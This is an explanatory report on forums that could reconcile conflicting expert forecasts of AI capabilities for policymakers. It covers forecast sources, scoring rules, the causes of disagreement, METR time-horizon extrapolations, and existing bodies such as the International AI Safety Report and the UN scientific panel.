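# Forums for reconciling conflicting expert forecasts of AI capabilities for policymakers

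## What is a forecasting forum, and what problem is it meant to solve?

A forecasting forum is a body in which people who make forecasts meet people who have to act on them. They compare the forecasts, work out which differences are real, and publish what they agree on and what they still doubt. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change is a well-known similar body, though its members assess published research and do not grade one another's predictions. In artificial intelligence, the case for such a body starts with expert forecasts of when very capable AI will arrive, which differ by decades.

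### The forecasts a minister could see today

In November 2026, an official briefing a minister on when AI will match people at most kinds of work could draw on four well-known sources. One is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of AI experts, the public and superforecasters (generalists with an unusually accurate record in forecasting tournaments). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the panel's most recent forecasts of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

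The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, forecasts when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering, a milestone it calls the "automated coder". In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028. His colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026).

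Metaculus, a website where anyone can post and revise forecasts, has two open questions about when AGI will arrive. The estimate for the harder one was September 2032 in March 2026, according to a copy on Longterm Wiki, and October 2032 on 26 July, according to Metaculus's own list of questions. On that list, the estimate for the easier one, "weakly general AI", was August 2028.

People who publish machine-learning research also make forecasts. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* is the fourth round of a survey that began in 2016. The Hungarian business site Portfolio reported its main forecast dates in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). They are earlier than the previous round's dates, which *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gave as 2047 for machines that beat people at every task and 2116 for the automation of every occupation.

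| Source | Date of the forecast | Target | Median | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | Most LEAP panelists agree that AGI exists | 2050 | It happens before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Same | 2047 | Same |
| AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo | April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Left unclear until August |
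| AI Productivity, on Lifland | April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2030 | Left unclear until August |
| Metaculus's list of questions | July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 | None |
| Metaculus's list of questions | July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 | None |
| Portfolio, on AI Impacts' survey | December 2024, published September 2026 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 | Science continues undisrupted (wording of the 2023 round) |
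| Portfolio, on AI Impacts' survey | December 2024, published September 2026 | Automation of every occupation becomes possible | 2098 | Same |

The AI Futures rows are already out of date. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved the dates slightly earlier and specified that they assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible. On 5 November, the research group METR published a report on Anthropic, where four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks. They concluded that AI development there was running very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out, so few outsiders can check the figure.

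Five days later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote that they all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless AI development is deliberately and substantially slowed. They mean roughly a system that a company would give up its entire human research staff to have. Such a company could presumably do without its programmers too, so the April dates for an automated coder no longer reflect the group's views.

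Not everyone moved that far. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of reaching the same milestone in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks in real work than the forecasts imply. LEAP's panelists answered six months before METR's report came out, and the table doesn't show how many would now answer differently.

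Outdated forecasts can mislead people as much as conflicting ones. In April 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a report written for decision-makers, gave 2047 as the median of the most recent large expert survey. By then, AI Impacts had held answers pointing to 2042 for more than a year but had not published them.

### The parts of a standing forum

A standing forum is a body that meets repeatedly, with a fixed procedure, to compare forecasts for people who must make decisions. It needs forecasters, as well as decision-makers who can say which answers would change what they do. Both groups work from one set of questions, so that a forecast of 2028 and a forecast of 2050 refer to the same event. The procedure sets whether people write down a number before they hear anyone else's, whether they speak under their own names, and when they may revise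 their forecasts. Each round ends in a published statement, and someone keeps the individual forecasts and grades them once the outcomes are known.

Existing ways of gathering forecasts have some of these parts. A survey has questions and forecasters, often many of them. AI Impacts, for example, sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and analysed 1,580 answers after screening. But a respondent who expects human-level AI in 2030 never has to explain why to one who expects it in 2100. LEAP also returns to the same people and collects their reasons. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.7 million words of these reasons. However, forecasters can give their reasons without responding to anyone else's.

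In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as a probability. Traders have money at stake, which gives them a motive to be accurate but not to explain their reasoning. Markets also tend to lack the questions that governments care about. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says they offer a small sample of general-interest questions and have been slow to try conditional forecasts, which predict one event assuming that another event or a policy happens. One reason is that organisers have to refund everyone's stake when the condition fails.

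Decision-makers read expert reports but do not participate in them. For example, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, in its passage on AI-assisted research, cites a pilot study of the chance that six years of AI progress, the amount made from 2018 to 2024, could soon fit into two. AI forecasting experts gave a median of 20%, and superforecasters gave 8%. A minister reading this learns that the groups differ by a factor of more than two but cannot ask a superforecaster why.

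A one-off workshop can supply that conversation, sometimes with a careful procedure. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes how MIT researchers took 272 experts through three rounds of the Delphi method in late 2025. The experts rated risks anonymously, saw their peers' reasoning, and revised their answers. A standing forum could use the same method, but it would also meet again, and participants would then revisit the previous year's numbers.

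Recording forecasts and checking them later was also how the psychologist Philip Tetlock responded when he noticed, in the 1980s, that respected analysts disagreed radically about where the Cold War was heading. As the columnist Tim Harford recounts in *الذكاء الاصطناعي يستطيع توقّع المستقبل.. فهل نتركه يفعل ذلك؟*, Tetlock gathered checkable forecasts from a wide range of experts and waited for the outcomes. The specialists turned out to be no more accurate than random guessing. Harford also argues for including decision-makers, since scenario exercises are valuable partly because they get experts and decision-makers thinking about the unexpected together. Participants could learn from a forum in this way even if its forecasts stayed poor.

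### How to read and score a forecast

A capability forecast is a dated or probabilistic statement about what AI systems will be able to do, not how widely people will use them. The two are easy to confuse. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* includes an estimate about occupations becoming "fully automatable", which sounds like a matter of capability, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* treats that estimate as also requiring economic deployment. Many capability forecasts are also trend forecasts, made by extending a measured series, such as benchmark scores, into the future.

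A probability forecast states how likely an event is, as a number between 0 and 1, usually with a deadline. A median date is the year by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. The spread around that date matters at least as much. LEAP's median expert gives a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, which means only a 50% chance that it arrives in the 26 years between.

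The 2050 date in those LEAP figures applies only if most panelists agree AGI exists before 2100, and the median expert gives that an 80% chance. The chance by 2050 is therefore about 40% (0.8 × 0.5), not 50%, and it reaches 50% in the late 2050s. Both estimates are rough, because medians of separate answers do not strictly multiply.

Murphy and colleagues found that roughly half of the variation in LEAP's expert forecasts comes from each person's own uncertainty and roughly half from disagreement between people. A pooled forecast, one number computed from many people's forecasts, does not separate the two. If three people answer 2028, 2035 and 2060, the median is 2035 and the mean is 2041, and neither shows that one of them expects the event in 2028. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) warns that a pooled forecast can also move because different people are answering, even if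 nobody has changed their mind. A forum therefore needs to publish who took part each time.

Resolution means settling a question as true or false, or at a value, by a rule set in advance. In late 2025, LEAP's median expert expected the best AI system to score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The rule was clear, and the experts' forecasts were far too low. But a reader commented under the post that 33% was five problems out of fifteen, which is a small sample for judging the forecasts.

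Questions about AGI are harder to settle. According to Longterm Wiki's copy, Metaculus's question on general AI includes concrete tests, such as passing a very hard Turing test and assembling a model Ferrari. LEAP's question depends on the later opinion of its own panelists. People who write questions this way can make mistakes with them. Comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* show that the institute revised the post and its report after readers found an error connected with such a question.

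Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events occur. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the events she gives a 70% chance will happen. Assessing calibration takes many resolved questions, and calibration alone does not make forecasts useful. Someone who gives every coin toss a 50% chance of heads is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts do not help anyone predict the result.

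A scoring rule grades a probability forecast once the outcome is known. The Brier score is the squared distance between the probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

$$B = (p - o)^2$$

Lower scores are better, and a forecaster's overall score is the average across questions. Suppose that in April 2026 two people forecast whether any AI model would manage three-hour software tasks with 80% success on METR's test by the end of the year. On 8 May, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for one model, so the answer is yes.

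- The person who said 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04.
- The person who said 30% scores (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49.

The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

$$L = \ln p \ \text{ if the event happened}, \qquad L = \ln(1-p) \ \text{ if it did not}$$

Here the best possible score is 0 and worse scores are more negative.

- The person who said 80% scores ln 0.8 = −0.22.
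- The person who said 30% scores ln 0.3 = −1.20.

Both rules reward honest reporting. If a forecaster believes the probability is *q* but reports *p*, her expected Brier score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*². Its derivative with respect to *p* is 2(*p* − *q*), so her expected penalty is smallest when she reports what she believes. The rules differ in how they penalize confident mistakes. The Brier score never exceeds 1, while the logarithmic penalty grows without limit as the probability given to the true outcome approaches zero.

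Lifland and colleagues admit that even their most aggressive model-based forecast gave a probability of under 4% to AI speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more by November 2026. Less than three months after making that forecast, they infer a speed-up of that size from METR's report. If that inference is right, the forecast did badly, with a Brier score above 0.92 and a logarithmic score below −3.2. But these scores are only notional, because METR would not be surprised by an overall speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and nobody had set a rule for deciding the outcome.

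The best evidence of forecasting skill comes from short-range questions. According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, Barbara Mellers and her colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters could distinguish events that would happen from those that would not as reliably 300 days ahead as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead. The dates in the table above extend much further, up to 72 years away. Superforecasters have also not done especially well on recent AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts with what happened over the following 18 months. Superforecasters were among those who had underestimated progress most, AI experts were somewhat closer, and company leaders were a little too optimistic.

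### Three jobs

One job of a forecasting forum is to review divergent forecasts and show readers which gaps are differences of definition. Kokotajlo's 2028 is for an automated coder that can replace programmers, while LEAP's 2050 is for AGI that beats professionals in every desk occupation, so the two dates are not directly comparable. A fairer comparison uses the AI Futures group's forecast for systems that could automate all white-collar work. In November its members put the chance of such systems before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. The LEAP experts' forecasts imply about 20% by 2039, after multiplying by the probability of the condition they assumed. The two groups forecast at different times and under different assumptions, since one sets aside any deliberate slowdown, but most of that gap still looks like real disagreement. A forum's time is better spent on it than on the gap between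 2028 and 2050.

A forum can also identify where experts agree. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of five kinds of expert, reports that every group had shortened its estimates in recent years. An agreed statement should rule something out, so that a participant could sensibly have refused to sign it. Matching numbers are weaker evidence of agreement than they look. LEAP's experts and superforecasters, for example, often give similar forecasts but disagree deeply in their written reasons for them.

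A forum's third job is to state the uncertainty that remains. The same 80,000 Hours review concludes that the forecasts neither rule in nor rule out AGI arriving soon, which is fair but gives a minister very little to plan with. She needs probabilities for the dates that matter to her decisions, along with the conditions they depend on and the spread between forecasters. A forum does this job well if readers interpret those numbers correctly and if, over many questions, the probabilities match how often the events happen. It can do the other two jobs well and still fail at this one, for instance by explaining a disagreement clearly and then publishing a range that is much too narrow.

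## Why do forecasts of AI capabilities conflict?

Two people who give different dates for AGI may have different events in mind, or may have read the same question differently. They may also have seen different data, use different models of how AI progresses, or start from different beliefs about how fast technologies change the world. A meeting can clear up confusion over events and wording fairly quickly, and it can close some gaps in data if the people who hold the data will share it. Participants will usually still disagree about models and starting beliefs afterward, but they can at least work out what evidence would change their minds.

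### Different targets

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the American policy research organisation RAND, distinguishes three events that people often confuse. First, an AI system with a particular capability exists, probably inside the company that built it. Later, it comes into wide use in products and workplaces. Later still, it measurably changes productivity, jobs or national security. Computer scientists usually forecast when a capability will first appear, while economists usually forecast its effects. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right.

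Forecasts also differ in how capable a system must be to count as "AGI". Some people use the term for a system that matches a typical worker in most professions. Others mean one that matches the best experts at almost every cognitive task, or one that can automate AI research. These differences affect the advice that ministers get. In policy exercises that RAND ran in 2024, participants' recommendations varied greatly with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

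Conflict caused by differing definitions is the easiest to remove. A forum's organisers can send every forecaster the same definition before anyone gives an estimate, and ask separately about capability, use and effects.

### Different wording

People can give very different forecasts for what seems to be the same event. In the 2023 survey behind *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, AI Impacts asked 1,714 researchers when "high-level machine intelligence" would exist, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asked 774 about "full automation of labor", meaning that machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. It told both groups to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation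 too. Yet the survey's date was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, a gap of 69 years.

The survey team also found a gap of more than sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 rounds and offered several possible reasons for it. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering about all occupations, respondents had to forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job they expected to be among the last automated. Thinking about hard cases may have led them to give later dates. They may also have pictured physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks", or they may have forecast adoption despite the instruction. RAND's policy specialists misread the question as being about adoption, so some respondents probably did too.

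The dates in the latest survey, 2042 and 2098, are still 56 years apart. According to Portfolio, the survey team still does not know why the gap is so big.

Even when experts are given the same definition, their forecasts depend on how the question is asked. In 2023, AI Impacts gave half of its respondents fixed probabilities and asked for the matching years. It gave the other half fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and asked for probabilities. For high-level machine intelligence, answers to the first version implied a 50% chance within 17 years, compared with 34 years for the second. The team does not know which version is more accurate, so it gives them equal weight.

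The survey team then has to turn the answers into a date. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. The team fits a smooth curve to each set of three, averages the curves, and finds the year in which the average reaches 50%. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) points out that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgement calls. Those calls matter most for distant dates. If a person gave probabilities only for up to 50 years ahead, their probability for 2116 comes from the shape of the fitted curve.

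Organisers can also make mistakes when they report results, as with the error that readers found in LEAP's report. LEAP had asked experts to predict what share of the panel would later say that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario. The average answer was 23%, which the Forecasting Research Institute at first presented as the probability that the scenario would happen. The two differ because someone could be sure that progress will be moderate and still expect a quarter of the panel to call it rapid.

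In a forum, unlike in a survey, the chair can ask participants how they understood the wording of a question. Participants can also answer both versions of the question. Someone who expects AI to do every task by 2045 but every occupation only by 2110 then has to explain the difference or change one of the dates. This makes the forecasts more consistent, but not necessarily more accurate.

### Different data, models and starting beliefs

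People's experience of AI differs a lot. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) surveyed American adults and the staff of Anthropic, the AI company that published the study. Among adults who use AI at work, 26% said a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI's help, compared with 59% of Anthropic's staff. The staff may have better tools, more suitable work or more enthusiasm, but the answers alone do not show which. In a randomised trial that METR ran with early-2025 tools, experienced programmers believed AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower.

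AI companies keep some of the most useful data private. RAND's researchers say the best evidence of how much AI contributes to AI research is internal productivity figures and records of code changes. Surveys may also miss the people who see such records. Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading companies are probably under-represented in the AI Impacts sample, because those companies now publish less in the journals and conferences from which the survey draws its names. A forum could ask companies to share data in confidence, but it might then be unable to publish the evidence that changed its members' minds.

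Experts would still disagree if they shared their data. RAND's researchers observe that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. One reason is that they use different models. Some models predict AGI by estimating when the available computing power will match a reference point such as the human brain. Estimates of the brain's computing power vary by orders of magnitude, and modest changes in the assumptions can move the predicted date by decades. Updating these models with recent trends also moves their central estimates from 2040 to around 2030. If forum members ran each other's models on the same inputs, they could see how much of their disagreement came from the inputs and how much from the models.

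Forecasters' models depend on beliefs about which part of history is the best guide. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity, so a forecaster who starts from that case will expect a long delay between a capable AI system and its effects. Another may start from ChatGPT, which reached 100 million users in two months, and expect a short delay. A meeting can't prove which comparison is right, but it can record which one each forecaster relies on.

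### Three cruxes

A crux is a question whose answer would substantially change a person's forecast. RAND's report identifies three, concerning scaling, diffusion and takeoff. The team discloses that language models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) did the primary drafting, while the human researchers supplied the outline, checked the facts and revised the text. The researchers list the errors they caught, including references to papers that do not exist, but one passage still attributes to the AI Impacts survey a definition of high-level machine intelligence that comes from an older survey by other researchers. The report summarizes the arguments about the cruxes well, but a forum should check the original studies before relying on its summary.

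**Scaling.** Forecasters disagree about whether more computing power and data will be enough to take today's kind of AI system to AGI, or whether that will require fundamentally new ideas. Those who think scaling is enough point to scaling laws, the regular relationship between a model's error rate and the computing power and data used to train it, which have held across several orders of magnitude. They also point out that the systems have become competent at coding, mathematics and medicine, which they take as a sign that the systems are learning something general.

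Sceptics reply that a falling error rate may not lead to general intelligence. They cite models' failures on problems unlike their training data and inconsistent reasoning over many steps, although the study RAND cites for this is from 2024 and tested much weaker models than today's. They also expect that between 2026 and 2032 developers will run out of good public text written by people. Some go further and argue that current systems could not invent the kind of system that would replace them, so progress would have to wait for human insight.

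Higher benchmark scores won't settle the disagreement, because both camps expect them. RAND's researchers would check whether models that cost $10 billion or more to train can reliably handle new kinds of problem, cause and effect, and long chains of steps. But nobody has a good test for telling real generalisation from sophisticated pattern-matching. A forum could help by getting both camps to agree on a set of tasks before the next large model is trained.

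Forecasters disagree about diffusion, meaning how quickly AGI-level systems would transform the economy if they existed. This dispute is about use and effects, so people who agree completely on a capability forecast can still disagree about diffusion. Those who expect rapid change argue that very capable systems could solve the problems that slow their own adoption, and that competition between companies and countries would push everyone to use them. Those who expect slow change point to regulation, legal liability, the time it takes to reorganise a business, and the need to build robots and factories.

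The evidence so far fits both views. Consultants using GPT-4 did more and better work on tasks within the model's abilities, and worse work on tasks outside them. A study of Denmark's labour market found very little effect from AI up to early 2024. But electricity also took decades to raise measured productivity, so the lack of an early effect does not tell us much. RAND's researchers concede that this question may stay open until people can watch far more capable systems run into real obstacles. A forum that promised to resolve it soon would be overpromising.

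Forecasters also disagree about takeoff, which is how quickly AI will improve once it matches people at the most important cognitive tasks. Part of this disagreement is again about definitions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom measures takeoff by the time from human-level AI to superintelligence, and calls it slow if it takes decades or longer. The AI researcher Paul Christiano calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year. Christiano's slow takeoff would still be the fastest economic growth in history.

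Forecasters disagree mainly about what will happen when AI does much of the work of AI research. Some expect AI to speed up research slightly, then modestly, then dramatically, with visible effects at each stage. Others think a feedback loop inside a company could squeeze years of progress into months or weeks before outsiders noticed. Still others expect shortages of hardware, data or theoretical insight to hold progress back for a decade or more, even after AI can do the research itself. Tests in 2024 gave some support to more than one of these views. AI agents beat human experts at short research-engineering tasks, but the humans made better use of extra time.

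The most direct evidence would be the share of AI research done by AI and its effect on the pace of progress. Both matter because, if new ideas keep getting harder to find, companies may need ever more automation just to maintain the same pace. METR's partly redacted November report on Anthropic is evidence of this kind. Regular figures from several companies, in a form that independent experts could examine, would help more than further debate.

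### Disagreement about AI and disagreement about its effects

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a 2026 working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues tried to measure how much each of these disputes contributes to the overall disagreement among economists. They described three levels of AI capability that the world might reach by 2030, from a slow scenario in which AI is a useful assistant to a rapid one in which it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. Between October 2025 and February 2026, 69 economists gave a probability for each scenario and forecast the American economy both overall and under each scenario.

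The economists disagreed a good deal about AI. A quarter gave the slow scenario a probability of about 17% or less, and another quarter gave it 60% or more. Their growth forecasts were much closer together. The median forecast for annual GDP growth in 2025–2029 was 2.5% overall and 3.3% in the rapid scenario.

Karger and colleagues then pooled the forecasts and divided the total variance, a measure of how spread out the possible outcomes are, into four parts. For growth in 2025–2029 the split was as follows:

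| Source of the spread | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

On these figures, economists disagree far more about how a given level of AI would affect growth than about which level will arrive. The contrast is even sharper for labour-force participation in 2050 (39.7% against 0.2%). This contradicts the economist Tom Cunningham, who argued in 2025 that the dispute was mainly "about the AI, not about the economics".

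The economists disagreed about AI despite the 0.3%. The middle half of them gave the rapid scenario a probability between about 7% and 20%. But they thought rapid progress would add only about one percentage point to growth, so moving from 7% to 20% changes a growth forecast by only about 0.13 points. Among people who expected rapid AI progress to bring growth of 20% a year, the same disagreement would change growth forecasts far more.

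The method has other limits. The economists gave full ranges only for their overall forecasts and for the rapid scenario, so the calculation has to treat the slow and moderate scenarios as one. It therefore counts some disagreement about AI as disagreement about growth. That probably doesn't overturn the result, because the median growth forecasts for those two scenarios are only 0.6 points apart. Karger and colleagues also acknowledge that two people may have pictured different abilities under the same label, and they suspect that participants may have relied too heavily on the historical data in the survey.

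Sacher and colleagues found that 91% of Anthropic's staff, but only 39% of American adults, expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own job also expected higher unemployment. This link was about equally strong in each group, so the groups seem to differ mainly over what AI will be able to do. The study is limited because Anthropic was studying its own employees and because it covers only one economic effect. Its findings can still be consistent with the Chicago paper's, since economists may disagree mostly about AI's effects, while AI companies and the public disagree mostly about its capabilities. Forum organisers should therefore find out which dispute their own members are having, which they can do by copying the Chicago paper's method of collecting forecasts under fixed levels of capability.

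### Speed and threshold

Disputes about capability can be broken down further with METR's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes half the time. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has each model attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve to the results:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

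Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the model's horizon, and *β* sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a time horizon of 60 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later, one of 320 minutes. That is 2.4 doublings, or one every 3.7 months. Two models are not enough to establish a trend, and the estimated doubling time depends on which years are included. The same paper puts it at 89 days for models since 2024, 131 days since 2023, and about 196 days since 2019. Later estimates fall within that range. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gives 4.2 months for METR's stricter horizon at 80% success, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives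 roughly four months. People who accept all of METR's measurements can still disagree about whether the recent pace will last.

In May, METR put the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours". Suppose that 16 hours is the right starting point and that the horizon keeps doubling at a constant rate. If each doubling takes a time *D*, the time *T* until the horizon reaches *H* hours is

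$$T = D \times \log_2\!\left(\frac{H}{16}\right)$$

A task that takes a person one month (167 working hours) is about 3.4 doublings away, and one that takes a year (2,000 hours) is about 7.

| Threshold | Doubling every 89 days | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-month task | 10 months | 14 months | 22 months |
| One-year task | 20 months | 28 months | 45 months |

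One forecaster might expect "AI that can do long projects" in 10 months and another in 45, because the first has one-month tasks in mind and assumes the fastest trend, while the second has one-year tasks in mind and assumes the slowest. If the second forecaster also used one-month tasks, the gap would shrink from 35 months to 12. If she instead kept one-year tasks but assumed the fastest trend, it would shrink to 10. Participants can agree on a task length during the forum, since it is a choice about what to forecast, but they can settle the speed of the trend only by waiting for more data, which can take a long time.

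The table also shows how two people can seem to agree when they do not. Someone who sets the threshold at one-year tasks and expects the fastest trend will say 20 months, and someone who sets it at one-month tasks and expects the slowest trend will say 22. In a survey, their answers would look like near-consensus, although they disagree about both the threshold and the speed.

Participants would also need to agree on a success rate. If METR's May figure of 3 hours 6 minutes at 80% success doubles every four months, a one-month task is 23 months away instead of 14. Even 80% may be too low for a company deciding whether to hand over a project without supervision.

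Even the starting point is uncertain, because METR regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current set of tasks. To find the length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails, but the strongest models now complete most of the set. Their estimates therefore depend heavily on a few very long tasks and on the assumed shape of the curve. Assumptions had already affected the results in March, when a correction to METR's method lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. If the true horizon in May was 32 hours, every date in the table is too late by one doubling, or about three months on the fastest trend and more than six on the slowest.

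## Which bodies do this work now, and how?

Governments can look to four main bodies for advice on what AI may soon be able to do. Independent scientists write the International AI Safety Report and the reports of a new United Nations panel. The Forecasting Research Institute runs LEAP. The US Congress has ordered the Pentagon to set up a committee of senior officials to plan for AGI, which may not have started work. None of the four was designed mainly to reconcile conflicting forecasts, but each has some of the parts such a forum would need.

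### The International AI Safety Report

The countries at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, asked for a shared account of the evidence on general-purpose AI. The UK government commissioned it as the *International AI Safety Report*, with the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as chair. More than 100 experts now contribute. For the 2026 report, 29 nations, the UN, the European Union and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) each nominated one member of an advisory panel.

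These advisers gave "technical feedback only", and the experts have full discretion over the report's content, according to the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025). A government's nominee can object to a passage but can't insist on a change. The nominee need not be an official. Australia's was Liming Zhu, a research director at the national science agency, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *First key update* (2025). The experts make no policy recommendations, so ministers and their staff mostly just read the report.

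The first full edition of the International AI Safety Report came out in January 2025. By October, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl were explaining in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* why they had to publish an update early. If METR's 50% time horizon doubles every four months, it grows more than fourfold in the roughly nine months between the two. A second update, on safeguards and risk management, followed on 25 November. The next full edition appeared on 3 February 2026, shortly before governments met at an AI summit in India, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026).

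The International AI Safety Report handles disagreement by describing it. When the interim version came out, the UK government said it deliberately included different views and noted where experts agreed, disagreed or were unsure. For numbers, the report can use outside surveys, as the 2026 edition did with a pilot study on whether six years of AI progress could soon happen in two. But public accounts of how experts produce the report mention no step where forecasters respond to each other or where anyone later checks whose forecast was closer.

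### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

In a single 2025 resolution, the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which assesses the evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss how to respond to it.

The United Nations (2026) selected the panel's 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates. They come from 37 countries and serve in a personal capacity, not on behalf of a government or company. Most are scientists, doctors or economists, but they also include a philosopher and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, who co-chairs the panel with Bengio. Bengio therefore leads both of the main international assessments. If the two reports agree, a minister shouldn't count them as two fully independent opinions.

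At the United Nations briefing that launched the preliminary report on 1 July 2026, Ressa told reporters that the members had taken up their posts in February and written the report in about a month and a half, with figures running to May. The United Nations (2026) expects the first comprehensive report in 2027, with shorter thematic briefs as AI develops.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* (2026) has a chapter on AI "science, advances and trajectories". When co-chairs Ressa and Bengio presented the findings, they said progress was accelerating and pointed to trends already measured. Ressa cited Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions that experts wrote to be too hard for AI, on which the best score had risen from 8% to 45% in 16 months. Bengio added that some measures of technical progress had doubled every few months for several years.

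Bengio told reporters that if AI's capabilities keep growing, the gap between the haves and the have-nots will probably grow too. He also warned that capabilities were improving faster than methods of managing risk, and that this could lead to catastrophe.

These statements are useful, but they are not capability forecasts, because they contain no dates or probabilities. A reader could try to make a forecast from the exam scores. If the best score kept rising at the same rate, it would reach 100% in about May 2028. But one expert might reject the assumption of a constant rate, and another might accept it but deny that a minister could learn anything about jobs or security from a perfect score. Even if the trend is published, someone still has to get both experts to explain their reasoning.

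The panel publishes only what all its members accept. Ressa explained that the most contested findings needed the most evidence and the most negotiation, and she called the result "the minimum we all agree on". A government will find it hard to dismiss such findings as the opinion of one camp, but they may hide a wide spread of views. If ten members expected AGI by 2030 and thirty did not, all forty could still sign a sentence about rapid progress, and readers would not learn about the split.

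The panel makes no policy recommendations. When a reporter at the launch asked why it had not recommended an international body to examine new AI models before companies release them, the co-chairs replied that this was a matter for governments. Bengio said recommendations would politicise the panel's work and damage its ability to provide scientific evidence.

Governments discussed the findings at the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia chaired it, and the panel presented its report on the first day. The organisers had received more than 1,500 written submissions from governments, companies, civil society and individuals. The next Dialogue will be in New York in May 2027.

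In Geneva, officials could question the scientists directly. But the scientists had finished their text five days earlier, and the programme was very broad, with four themes: AI's opportunities and implications, divides between countries, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights. According to IISD, a research institute that follows UN meetings, the Secretary-General named safety, red lines, capacity and transparency as policy priorities in his speech.

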